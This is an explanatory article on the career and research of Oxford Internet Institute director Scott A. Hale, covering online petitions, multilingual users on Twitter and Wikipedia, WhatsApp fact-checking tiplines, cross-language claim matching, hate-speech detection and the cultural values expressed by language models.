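# The career and research of Scott A. Hale

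## Education and posts at Oxford, Meedan and the Alan Turing Institute

Scott A. Hale is a computational social scientist at the University of Oxford. He has been Director of the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the university department that studies how the internet and related technologies affect society, since January 2026, and its Professor of Social Data Science since August 2026. He is also Director of Research at Meedan, a nonprofit that builds software for journalists and civil-society groups. He uses large digital datasets and methods from computer science to study social questions, mostly about who can find information, in which language, and how it spreads.

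His early papers dealt with blogs, Wikipedia, Twitter and petition websites. More recently he has turned to artificial intelligence, and his current Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Professor Scott A. Hale*, lists "LLM alignment" first among his research interests. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Alignment means making an AI system behave according to the goals or values of the people it serves. Developers often pursue it by training or judging a model with human feedback, which is people's ratings of model responses or choices between them. Hale and his co-authors have asked whose feedback developers should use.

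### Florida, Okinawa and the move to Oxford

Hale earned degrees in computer science, mathematics and Spanish at Eckerd College in St. Petersburg, Florida. As a student, he worked on Darwin, a program that helps marine scientists identify individual bottlenose dolphins. Adult dolphins have distinctively shaped dorsal fins, which Clabby compares to fingerprints in *Computing Dolphin Fin Photo IDs*. According to the DARWIN Research Group, the program compares a photograph of an unknown fin with a database of known animals and lists the closest matches in ranked order.

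The program needs an outline of the fin, and users had to do much of the tracing by hand, which was slow and hard on the eyes. In 2012 Hale published *Unsupervised Threshold for Automatic Extraction of Dolphin Dorsal Fin Outlines*, which describes a way to automate the tracing. The method converts the colour photograph to shades of grey, chooses a brightness cut-off that separates the fin from its background, then tidies the shape that remains. The difficult step is choosing the cut-off without a person's help, so the paper introduces a measure of jaggedness, "pixelarity", on the reasoning that a jagged result means a poor separation. The method successfully extracted the outline in roughly 93% of images.

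After graduating, Hale moved to Japan and worked at the Okinawa Prefectural Education Centre. According to *Dr Scott A. Hale*, an earlier version of his Oxford Internet Institute profile, he developed English immersion curricula with public school teachers and worked with IT professionals to run online training for staff and students on outlying islands.

He came to the OII in October 2009, in the first cohort of its master's degree. Andrew Graham, a former Master of Balliol College, led the OII's creation in 2001, and William Dutton became its first permanent director the following year. The department was among the first centres to study the social effects of the internet and has always been multidisciplinary. Its subjects now include AI, digital platforms and autonomous agents.

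Hale began his doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford in October 2010 and remained a doctoral student until January 2015. His thesis, *Global connectivity, information diffusion, and the role of multilingual users*, studies people who use Wikipedia and Twitter in more than one language. The thesis is dated 2014, while his earlier profile gives 2015 as the year he completed the degree. Oxford's online archive added the thesis in July 2015.

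### Data scientist, and *Political Turbulence*

Hale has worked at the OII without a break since his master's year, often in two posts at once.

| Period | Post at the OII |
|---|---|
| May 2010 – December 2014 | Research Assistant |
| January 2015 – May 2016 | Data Scientist |
| June 2016 – August 2018 | Senior Data Scientist and Research Fellow |
| February 2017 – December 2018 | Social Data Science Programme Director |
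| September 2018 – August 2026 | Senior Research Fellow |
| January 2019 – December 2020 | Co-Director of the MSc in Social Data Science |
| December 2020 – August 2026 | Associate Professor |
| January 2026 – present | Director |
| August 2026 – present | Professor of Social Data Science |

The best-known work from Hale's early posts, *Political Turbulence* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2015), is about politics rather than language. It examines how social media affect people's decisions to join a political cause, now that joining can take a single click. Helen Margetts, a political scientist who was then director of the OII, wrote it with Peter John of University College London and with Hale and Taha Yasseri, both of the OII. Much of the evidence came from petitions to the British government. Political scientists had relied heavily on surveys, in which people report what they did or think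 they would do. A petition website records what people actually did, and it covers the petitions that nobody signed as well as the famous ones.

Hale led the first of the petition studies, *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013). The study used a script to visit the Downing Street petition site every day for two years and record the signatures on all 8,326 petitions. The government promised an official reply to petitions with 500 signatures, but only 6% reached that number. Of the 534 that did, 230 reached it on the day they opened, and the median time was two days.

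Daily counts could not show what happened within that first day. When the government opened a new site in August 2011, the group collected the numbers every hour. The new site also required many more signatures: 10,000 for a reply and 100,000 for a debate in Parliament. In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) tracked 19,789 petitions with a total of 7.3 million signatures. Half had exactly one signature, 0.7% reached 10,000, and 0.1% reached 100,000. Hale collected the data, Yasseri did the analysis and modelling, and Margetts designed the project.

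Their model is short enough to write out. If a petition has *N*(*t*) signatures *t* hours after its launch, then an hour later it has

*N*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*t*) × (1 + *μ* *r*(*t*)).

Here *μ* is the petition's own appeal, which differs from one petition to the next. The "outreach factor", *r*(*t*), is the same across the site and measures how well existing signatures bring in new ones when a petition is age *t*. With a constant *r*, signatures would grow exponentially. In the data, *r* fell to 0.1% within ten hours, and after a day a petition's outcome was virtually settled. This was a surprise because, in theories of collective action, support usually follows an S-shaped curve, building slowly until it reaches a critical mass and only then growing quickly. Successful petitions had no slow phase. Yasseri and his co-authors suggest that signing takes so little effort that plenty of people are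 willing, and the organiser's problem is to reach them while the link is still recent in their feeds. About half of the site's visitors arrived from Facebook or Twitter.

None of this proves that early signatures cause later ones, since a petition with many supporters would do well on its first day and every day after. A better test became possible in March 2012, when the government added to the website's homepage a list of the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour. Hale, John and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data*, compared the ten months before the change with the twelve months after it. The total number of signatures per day did not change significantly, but the most popular petitions gained at the expense of the rest. A petition's rank in the list mattered even after the researchers allowed for how fast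 it had already been growing. So some people do sign petitions because others have. The four researchers, who contributed equally to the paper, call them "aimless petitioners", visitors who come to the homepage looking for something to sign.

The book also includes experiments on personality. Presenting it at MIT, Margetts said that extroverts are more willing than introverts to act first, according to MIT Media Lab's *How do Social media Shape Collective Action?* The book's main finding is that most attempts at online mobilisation fail, and that the few large successes are hard to predict and often do not last. The authors therefore argue that social media are producing a chaotic form of pluralism, in which causes suddenly gain support without the organisations that used to sustain them.

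The petition data support the first part of that claim better than the second. Signing a petition involves about as little effort or risk as any political act, but the book also covers revolutions. Ethan Zuckerman, who chaired the MIT event, asked whether mobilisation without risk or danger is something entirely different. Margetts answered that British political culture too readily assumes that politics has to hurt, though she granted that institutions would have to catch up. *Political Turbulence* won the W. J. M. Mackenzie Prize in December 2017. The Political Studies Association's *Nominations open for Mackenzie Book Prize* describes the prize as the annual award for the best book in political science.

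### Teaching, Meedan and the Turing fellowship

By then Hale was running the OII's degree programme in Social Data Science, which he had helped to set up and which trains students to do the kind of research just described. His own course covers how to measure and improve the efficiency of Python code and how to spread a computation over many machines. In 2022 Oxford's Social Sciences Division gave him a Teaching Excellence Award. From December 2020 he was both a senior research fellow, whose main job is research, and an associate professor, who at Oxford also teaches and supervises students. He also leads a research group, the Equitable Access to Quality Information Lab.

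Since 2019 he has worked with Meedan, a nonprofit that develops tools for finding and sharing reliable information and runs regional programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean, North Africa and Western Asia, and the Asia-Pacific. According to Meedan's *Our team* page, his task as director of research is to connect academic work with the needs of its partners, programmes and products. Much of his research on fact-checking across languages grew out of this post. Meedan is linked to the OII through staff as well as papers, as one of its research scientists holds the OII's master's degree in social data science.

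Older biographies, including one from the Oxford Internet Institute, also describe him as a Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. That was accurate for a time. Turing Fellows are established researchers at partner universities who take part in the institute's network while keeping their university jobs. *Turing Fellowships for Social Sciences academics* (2021), from Oxford's Social Sciences Division, lists Hale among 33 Oxford researchers in a national cohort of 400. The fellowships ran for twelve months from 1 October 2021, according to *Alan Turing Institute announces 2021/22 cohort of Turing Fellows* (2021), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science.

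Hale said at the time that he was delighted to be "continuing my association" with the institute, so he had some earlier connection. It was probably with the public policy programme, since The Alan Turing Institute's *Scott Hale* lists both that programme and the fellowship under past affiliations. The institute's record gives no dates, so the fellowship may have been renewed after September 2022. It has since ended, and his current OII profile omits it.

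Hale's fellowship came from the institute's own scheme, which is separate from the similarly named Turing AI Fellowships. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* describes the latter as a national programme to recruit and keep leading AI researchers, which the institute delivers jointly with UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, and the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. The University of Oxford's *Two Oxford University professors appointed first Turing Artificial Intelligence Research Fellows* (2021) reported that Philip Torr and Michael Wooldridge were among the programme's first five World-Leading Researcher Fellows in July 2021. Hale's fellowship began two months later.

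### Director of the OII

The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) announced on 27 October 2025 that Hale would succeed Victoria Nash as director, with Kathryn Eccles as his deputy. Nash's term ended in December and Hale's began in January 2026. A photo caption on his profile lists him as director from 2025, which is the year of the announcement rather than the year he started.

Directors usually serve for three years. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII 25th Anniversary Founding Stories Panel* (2026) describes what Hale's predecessors Margetts and Nash did in the post. Under Margetts, the department grew, hired from new disciplines and became the only social science department among the Turing Institute's founders. Nash created a research programme with the Dieter Schwarz Foundation and regularised academic contracts. The director's work leaves less time for students, and Hale warns applicants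 that he will probably take on very few new doctoral candidates, if any.

When he was appointed, he said he wanted to build on Nash's work and "advance research that explores the evolving relationship between technology and society". In an interview with BBC Radio Oxford in January 2026, he discussed who is responsible for regulating technology and argued for healthy scepticism as AI becomes part of more people's lives. In his own research, he plans to evaluate AI systems as people encounter them, including both the model and its surrounding tools, and to study how they affect the tasks people use them for.

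In *Personal Reflections on Twenty-Five Years of the Oxford Internet Institute*, Dutton (2026), the department's founding director, asked whether it could keep its research independent now that AI and social media have become so contentious. Dutton was concerned with the emotional and political climate, but funding can also affect independence, and Hale has publicly declared his. His post at Meedan is externally funded. Over five years his work has also been supported by Meta, Google and Twitter; public bodies including UK Research and Innovation and the US National Science Foundation; the Omidyar Network, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Lloyd's Register Foundation; the Alan Turing Institute; and two defence research organisations, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and Singapore's DSO National Laboratories. He has advised Meedan, the UK government and two media ventures,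 the Daily Edit and Town Square News.

Some of these funders run the platforms or build the kinds of models that he studies. The declaration lists them without amounts or dates and does not match them to papers, so readers have to check each paper to see who funded it. The Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the hourly petition study.

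## Multilingual users as links between language communities

People who read different languages can see very different information on the same website. In 2010, Hecht and Gergle reported that the English Wikipedia, by far the largest edition, had counterparts to only 51% of the German edition's articles. Research on social networks suggested that people group together by language, but also that a short chain of contacts connects almost any two users of a large platform. Both can be true only if some people link the groups. In his doctoral thesis, *Global connectivity, information diffusion, and the role of multilingual users*, Hale investigated who these people are, what information they pass between groups, and how a platform's design helps or hinders them.

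Eric Meyer and Sandra González-Bailón of the OII supervised the thesis. It covers two platforms that handle language in nearly opposite ways. Wikipedia has a separate encyclopaedia for each language, while a Twitter user had one profile, and followers received all of that user's posts, whatever the language. In *Impact of platform design on cross-language information exchange* (2012), Hale had already compared how links to outside websites cross languages on the two platforms.

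### Who counts as multilingual

Twitter did not tell researchers which languages its users knew, so Hale (2014), in *Global Connectivity and Multilinguals in the Twitter Network*, inferred them from users' tweets. He used Google's language-detection software to label each tweet, and counted a user as using a language if at least two, and at least 20%, of their tweets were in it. He classed users who met both conditions for two or more languages as multilingual.

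An account counts as multilingual if at least two of its tweets, and at least 20% of the total, are in a second language. A hypothetical account with eight tweets in English and two in Spanish qualifies, because Spanish makes up exactly 20%. An account with sixteen English tweets and two Spanish ones does not, because only 11% are in Spanish. An account with three English tweets and one Spanish tweet also fails, because it has only one tweet in Spanish.

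The thresholds exist because software often misjudges the language of short texts. Hale checked samples by hand and found that, in the worst cases, the software mislabelled slightly under 20% of a very active user's tweets. They are less effective for quieter accounts, where two mislabelled tweets out of eight are enough to make someone look multilingual.

The definition is based on the languages people write in, which can differ a lot from those they can speak or read. Someone fluent in Japanese who tweets only in English counts as monolingual, while someone who struggles through a few posts in Spanish may count as multilingual. This is probably one reason Hale found that only 11% of users on Twitter and 15% on Wikipedia were multilingual, when by common estimates about half of all people speak two or more languages.

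### Taking people out of the Twitter network

The Twitter data came from a 1% sample of all tweets between 11 and 29 June 2011, a period without major world events. Hale linked two users whenever one mentioned, replied to or retweeted the other. He left out users with fewer than four tweets, and users whom nobody in the sample had mentioned or retweeted, who were more likely to be spammers. The largest connected part of the network had 916,836 users, of whom 103,645 were multilingual.

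To see whether language shaped the network, Hale first grouped users into clusters by their contacts alone. An algorithm gave every user a different label, and each user then repeatedly took on the most common label among their contacts until the labels settled. Users who ended up with the same label formed a cluster. In 12,740 of the 17,480 clusters, every member had the same main language. When he shuffled the languages at random among the users, this was true of about 22 clusters.

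The separation was stronger for some languages than for others. Japanese users sent 99.5% of their mentions and retweets to other Japanese users, and English users sent about 90% to other English users. One cluster of more than 37,000 people was only 55% English and included 42 languages.

Next came the removal test. A bridge is a person whose removal cuts groups of other people off from each other, so Hale deleted all the multilingual users and measured how badly the network broke up. Deleting a ninth of the people in any network will do some damage. He therefore compared the result with three others:

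- deleting the same number of monolingual users, chosen at random;
- deleting the same number of users of any kind, chosen at random;
- deleting the multilingual users from an artificial network, in which everyone kept the same number of contacts but the links ran between random people.

The artificial network was needed because multilingual users had more contacts than other users, which alone might have made them important. Removing them from the real network produced more fragments, and larger ones on average, than any of the alternatives.

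Hale also removed the users of one language at a time. Removing everyone who wrote mainly in English cut off 2.7% of the remaining users (roughly 15,000 people) from the main network, more than removing any other language's users did. Removing the multilingual users cut off 3.7% (roughly 30,000 people), although there were three and a half times as many English users.

The difference arises because most people who relied on an English user for their connection to the network were English users too, so the same deletion removed them rather than isolating them. Multilingual users are spread across many pairs of languages. Deleting them leaves their monolingual contacts on both sides, and some of those contacts lose their only connection to the rest of the network.

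The comparison is therefore a little unfair to English, and both percentages are small. Over 96% of the remaining users were still connected after every multilingual user was removed, so many people who write in only one language also mention or retweet people who write in another. Multilingual users do far more linking than expected for their numbers, but Twitter would not have split into separate language networks without them.

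### What multilingual editors do on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors have to go to another language edition deliberately. For *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing* (2014), Hale recorded edits to 46 language editions over 32 days in July and August 2013. He excluded minor edits, anonymous edits and automated accounts, some of which he identified because they never paused for more than six hours. This left 55,568 active editors. He counted anyone who edited two or more editions as multilingual, so a single edit in a second language could be enough.

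By this looser rule, 15.4% of the editors were multilingual, and they made 30.1% of the edits. Most of those edits were in their main language, and only 2.6% of all edits came from people working outside their main edition. Hale warns against concluding that knowing more languages makes people more active, since the most enthusiastic editors may simply end up editing several editions.

Wikipedia also provides a check on the Twitter figures, because each edition has a known language, while software has to guess the language of a tweet. Over half of the people tweeting mainly in Italian seemed to use another language too, but Italian Wikipedia editors were less multilingual than the size of their edition would predict. The two sites attract different people, but mislabelled tweets may also explain part of the difference.

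An editor who carries information from one language edition to another will usually edit articles on the same subject in both. A quarter of the multilingual editors had edited the main-language counterpart of every article they edited in a second language, while 43% had not edited any of the counterparts. Excluding articles that had no counterpart, the shares were 37% and 34%. Many multilingual editors therefore write about different subjects in each language, which limits how much they can be said to connect the two. They may still have read the main-language article first, but the data do not cover reading.

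Recent political posts show a similar pattern. *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (2025) covers the 2024 US election and includes 13,864 users who posted in both English and Spanish. These users wrote more about the Democratic Party in English than in Spanish.

Some of the Wikipedia evidence gives more support to the idea that multilingual users link language communities. Each edition tends to give extra prominence to places where people speak its language, but editions with more multilingual editors tend to do this less. The correlation across 15 editions was −0.67, though it fell to −0.33 without English and Japanese. Also, 44% of the articles that multilingual users edited in a second language had no monolingual editors that month.

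In *Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015), Hale studied edits to English and Japanese articles connected with Okinawa, where he had once lived and where a large American military population lives among Japanese speakers. Editors who worked in both languages made unusually large edits in their main language and small ones in the other. To find out what their work consisted of, Hale read 496 edits by 70 of these editors and sorted them into types, with some edits belonging to more than one.

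| Type of edit | In main language | In second language |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text, references or articles | 31% | 26% |
| Changing existing text | 21% | 19% |
| Maintenance, such as templates and categories | 33% | 24% |
| Deleting text or undoing an edit | 12% | 6% |
| Images | 9% | 18% |
| Links between language editions | 3% | 18% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Those in the other rows suggest that people choose tasks that need less command of the language, such as adding a picture. Some tasks particularly suit an outsider. For example, 15% of the Japanese editors' edits to the English edition corrected the spelling of Japanese words in the Latin alphabet or added the Japanese characters. Second-language editors' changes survived later revisions about as well as other editors' changes.

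These editors' choice of articles is more of a problem for bridging. In their second language, they worked mostly on subjects that already had an article in both languages, although more subjects had an article in only one. They seldom worked on subjects that had no article in their main language. Hale later joined a larger study of more than 15,000 multilingual editors, *Understanding Editing Behaviors in Multilingual Wikipedia* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2016). The researchers found that people who mainly edit the Spanish or German edition make more complex edits there than people who edit it as a second language.

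### Does information actually cross?

Hale acknowledged that multilingual users in his Twitter study might connect two language groups without passing information between them. He had not traced whether their monolingual followers shared the foreign-language posts they received, and he thought these followers might skip those posts.

In *Bridging Nations*, Mendelsohn, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied this question using data on millions of European Twitter users. They paired countries with different main languages, such as Germany and Turkey. For example, they tested whether people in Germany who posted in German but not Turkish were more likely to share Turkish material if they had exchanged mentions with someone who posted in both languages. To measure this, they identified the hashtags and web domains most typical of each language.

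People with multilingual contacts may also be more active or more popular, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore estimated each user's chance of having such a contact from follower numbers, account age, posting rate and similar facts. They divided users into 25 groups with similar chances, then compared users with and without such contacts within each group.

Having a multilingual contact multiplied a user's odds of sharing a domain from the other language by about 16, and a hashtag by about 4. The effect on domains is less dramatic than it sounds, because hardly anyone shares them otherwise and small probabilities inflate odds ratios. Mendelsohn and colleagues also found that posting in two languages raised a user's betweenness centrality by 13.5%. This measures how often the shortest path between two other people runs through that user.

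In separate analyses of each country pair, about half showed a clear increase in sharing and very few showed a decrease. Multilingual contacts had a larger effect between distant countries, and a larger effect for politics and job advertisements than for entertainment, which also spreads in many other ways.

This is much better evidence than position alone, and it seems safe to say that multilingual users help information cross between languages. The sixteenfold estimate is less certain, because the researchers matched people on their Twitter activity and had no information about their families or the languages they could read. A German user with Turkish-speaking friends may have Turkish parents, and might have shared Turkish news without any help from those friends. The outcome also does not record where a user found a link.

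### Advice for platforms

Hale's simplest recommendation is that platforms let people choose several preferred languages. In *Design for multilinguals* (2014), he gives an example from Google's app store. When his tablet was set to English, the store showed an app's average rating from 27 reviews but none of the reviews themselves, and the web version displayed the message "Be the first to review this application". The reviews were in Japanese, which he reads, but he had to switch the whole tablet to Japanese to see them.

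In *Multilingualism research featured in The Guardian* (2015), Hale also suggests letting people search several Wikipedia editions at once. He based more specific proposals on the Okinawa results. Editors rarely found subjects that their main edition lacked, so he proposed recommending articles on those subjects to them. Because they wrote most in their main language, he thought platforms would have more success asking them to translate into it than out of it. He also suggested that images could give newcomers an easy first task in a second language.

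However, showing people more foreign-language content does not always help them. Hale and Eleta (2017), in *Foreign-language Reviews*, asked Americans to choose between three London bicycle tours. The analysis covered 416 native English speakers with little or no Spanish. One tour had three English reviews, another had three in English and three in Spanish, and the third had six in English. The tour with six English reviews won 45% of the choices. The Spanish reviews made no difference, as 27% chose the tour that had them and 28% chose the one with only three English reviews.

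When translations were available, around a quarter of the participants clicked for one. Those who did were more likely to pick the tour with Spanish reviews, though they may have been more interested in it to begin with. Hardly any of the participants could read Spanish, so the experiment is weak evidence about the multilingual users Hale had in mind in 2014. It does give platforms a reason to let users choose which languages they see, as he had recommended in his thesis, rather than showing every language to everyone.

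## Access to reliable information across languages

Multilingual users can pass on reliable information only if someone has produced it, and in many languages little exists. Hale's lab at the Oxford Internet Institute, the *Equitable Access to Quality Information Lab (eaqilab)*, aims to help people in every community find reliable information, understand it and judge whether to trust it. The lab argues that efforts to close the digital divide have concentrated on connectivity for too long. Language barriers, weak digital skills, misleading content and personal attacks also keep people from good information. For example, a Telugu speaker with a phone and mobile data may receive a false medical rumour in Telugu when the only article correcting it is in English.

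The lab also argues that current advances in AI are "largely designed for the global north", meaning richer countries. Hale's joint studies of fact-checking, hate speech and language models support some parts of this broad claim better than others. Fact-checking is uneven across languages. According to *Lost in translation* (2023), the International Fact-Checking Network had 112 active member organisations in 75 countries, but more fact-checkers worked in English than in other languages.

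### Tiplines on WhatsApp

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipients can read a message. The company cannot scan messages for false claims unless a recipient reports them, and fact-checkers cannot search them. Fact-checkers can instead rely on recipients through a tipline, a messaging account to which people send doubtful content. A fact-checking organisation advertises a WhatsApp number, and people forward texts, pictures or links to it. If the organisation has already checked the claim, software can send the answer at once. Otherwise a fact-checker decides whether to investigate, and the person who forwarded it may get a reply later.

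PROTO, an Indian social enterprise, ran one of the first tiplines during India's 2019 general election, using Meedan's software. Between March and June it received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were unique: 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links. In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) compared these with messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. Ashkan Kazemi, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, was the first author, and Hale the last of five.

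The tipline had received 67% of the images and 23% of the texts that people shared more than 100 times in the public groups. By comparison, published Indian fact-checks and the tweets they covered matched only 10% of the popular texts. About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, probably because they were already circulating in private chats. Three-quarters of the distinct images sent to the tipline never appeared in those groups.

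The researchers hired a journalist to examine 559 groups of similar texts and find out what people were asking about. Of these, 257 contained a checkable claim, and most of the rest were advertising or messages about the tipline. The most common election claim was that voters missing from the electoral roll should demand a "challenge vote". People submitted it 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages. Another popular rumour was that three blue ticks on a WhatsApp message meant the government had seen it.

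On average, half of a claim's submissions arrived within five hours, only slightly slower than the growth of the petitions Hale had studied earlier. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale (2025) studied 580 claims in English, Hindi and Telugu that 451 people had sent to a group of Indian fact-checkers. The fact-checkers needed longer, generally taking a couple of days to debunk a new claim. About two-thirds of the tips were out of scope or lacked enough information for a verdict. Some people sent tips in more than one language. These figures cover only tips that fact-checkers dealt with, so they leave out people who never got an answer.

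A tipline depends on people who have heard of it, doubt a message and choose to forward it. Someone who believes a rumour has little reason to send it in. In 2019, Hindi and English made up 82% of the messages with checkable claims, but PROTO had advertised most heavily in those languages, so the figure is a poor guide to where false claims were most common. The comparison with public groups is also limited because nobody knows how closely those groups resemble private conversations. The researchers had no record of the fact-checkers' replies, and they could show that a tipline finds popular content early but not that it changes what people believe or share.

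Kazemi, Hale and a third author worked for Meedan, whose software runs many tiplines. An earlier version of the paper, *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021), discloses this interest and adds that the authors alone chose the questions and methods.

### Matching claims

Claim matching finds messages that make the same factual claim, so that one fact-check can answer a rumour that arrives in 213 versions. For example, a fact-check of "Hot lemon water cures dengue" also answers "Garam nimbu paani se dengue theek ho jaata hai", which makes the same claim in Hindi, but not "Hot lemon water cures malaria", which makes a different claim in nearly the same words.

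1. A language model turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers. With only two, the original might be (0.8, 0.6), the Hindi message (0.7, 0.7) and the malaria message (1.0, 0.2).
2. Software measures the angle between two vectors *a* and *b* using their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Hindi message scores 0.99 against the original, and the malaria message 0.90.
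3. The software applies a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it groups the Hindi message with the original and can send the existing fact-check straight away.
4. A person reviews the weaker matches. The malaria message shares almost every word with the original, but evidence about dengue does not settle it, so the fact-checker rejects the match.

The first step was the obstacle, because good models for producing such vectors existed in English but not in many Indian languages. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, trained a multilingual "student" model to copy an English "teacher". They gave it pairs of an English sentence *s* and its translation *t*, and adjusted the student to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

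(*T*(*s*) − *S*(*s*))² + (*T*(*s*) − *S*(*t*))².

*T* and *S* are the teacher's and the student's vectors. The student's vectors for the English sentence and its translation therefore both end up close to the teacher's vector for the English sentence, and so to each other.

For the test, annotators judged 2,343 pairs of messages and fact-checks in five languages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. A perfect score is 1. LaBSE and LASER are earlier multilingual models from Google and Facebook.

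| Language | New model | LaBSE | LASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Malayalam | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| All five | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The new model did best in every language but still worked much better in English than in Tamil. The Tamil score is uncertain because it is based on only about 33 true matches. A second method, which also used the length of each text and the vectors themselves, was right 88% of the time in a test where half the pairs were true matches. Matches are much rarer on a real tipline, so there are more chances for false alarms.

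All these scores are for pairs within one language. Matches between languages were tested in a trial on the 2019 tipline messages. In 137 groups, the journalist saw examples in several languages, and in 132 of those groups the examples made the same claim. This is encouraging, but the trial could not measure how many matches the model missed.

Later work suggests that matching between languages is still harder. In *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), research teams had to find the right fact-check for a social media post. One entry, described in Rastogi's *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), had a correct answer among its first ten suggestions 92% of the time in the multilingual track and 80% in the cross-language track. Small changes in wording also cause problems, and *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that widely used models are highly sensitive to the edits people make as they pass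 a claim on. As one remedy, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, built a system that compared the overall meaning of two sentences and also checked whether they mentioned the same people, organisations and numbers.

In 2021 Meedan was already using the new model for more than twelve fact-checking organisations, with an automatic threshold of 0.95 and human review below it. Meedan reports that in 2025 its *Check* software ran 58 tiplines in 34 languages and dialects and served 143,631 people. The software now groups videos, images and audio with what Meedan calls "multilingual AI tools". Meedan does not say which model these tools use, so the 2021 scores may not describe the current system.

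### Hate speech in different languages

Platforms also use software to find hate speech, and Manuel Tonneau of Oxford has led two studies of how well the software works across languages. Hale is the fourth of seven authors on the first study and the seventh of ten on the second, which he helped design.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), published at a leading language-technology conference in 2025, tested hate speech detectors on ordinary tweets rather than specially assembled collections. The study used 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

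The researchers scored each detector by average precision, which measures how well it ranks hateful tweets above the rest. The average score was 87.2% on artificial test sentences and 40% on earlier research datasets, but only 9.4% on the real tweets. The detectors often mistook swearing and insults for hate, and merely offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones.

The best detectors averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. That gap fits the lab's complaint about AI, but the English result fits less well. English has the most training data, yet detectors scored 10.1% in it, about the same as in Arabic. They scored 42.9% on tweets from India.

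Tonneau and his co-authors suggest that the type of data matters more than the amount. Detectors did better where the groups targeted in research datasets resembled those targeted in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Much of the hate in real English tweets was political, which those datasets rarely cover. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on twelve samples. Average precision also tends to be lower where hate is rarer, and hateful tweets were about four times as common in the Indian sample as in the English one.

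Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, then examined what Twitter did about such posts. They expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets and found that 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, while hateful tweets, even violent ones, were only slightly more likely to.

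The detectors were too inaccurate to delete tweets on their own, but moderators could still use them to choose which tweets to review. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers simulated a system in which moderators read the highest-scoring tweets first, giving priority to those with more engagement. With the number of moderators the company had reported, this would have reduced people's exposure to hate by about a quarter. English, French and German speakers would have had meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers would have had almost none. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

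The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, and their cost estimates support this. The evidence that languages are treated unequally is weaker because it comes from the simulation, which used staffing figures from late 2023, a year after the tweets were posted, when Twitter had a new owner. The researchers found no clear difference between languages in actual removals, and Twitter left most hateful tweets online in every language studied.

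### Does a model that speaks a language share its speakers' values?

A chatbot can write good Danish and still express American opinions. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. They used the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ask representative samples of adults about subjects such as religion, work and family. For each question, they calculated the share of a country's population in favour.

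The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and to write their replies, because a model asked for its own opinion tends to agree with whatever the question proposes. They did this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese without naming a country, so the language was the only clue to the culture. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers then measured how closely the shares in favour followed those in the real survey across all the topics.

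They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three generations of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-4o. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched less closely. The best correlations with the survey were only about 0.4.

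The researchers also checked whether the answers were closer to American values than to local ones. This was true of five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. A general American bias would have appeared in Portuguese too, so the problem seems to vary with the language and the model.

The study tested six models, all now old. With only three in each family, it can show that language skill does not guarantee a match with the survey, but it reveals little about how the two are related. The models' answers also varied a lot when the researchers reworded a question. A model's consistency predicted its match with the survey better than its language skill did, so some of the apparent cultural gap may be noise.

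A newer test, *MSQA* (2026), supports the same conclusion, though it covers knowledge rather than values. It tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture, written from native sources in 11 language groups. Models that performed well across languages could still do much worse on these questions, and letting them look up information helped only a little and unevenly. Their confidence also tended to stay high for cultures they had little knowledge of, so a user would have had little warning that an answer was wrong.

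## Whose feedback shapes AI, and what relationships with AI do to users

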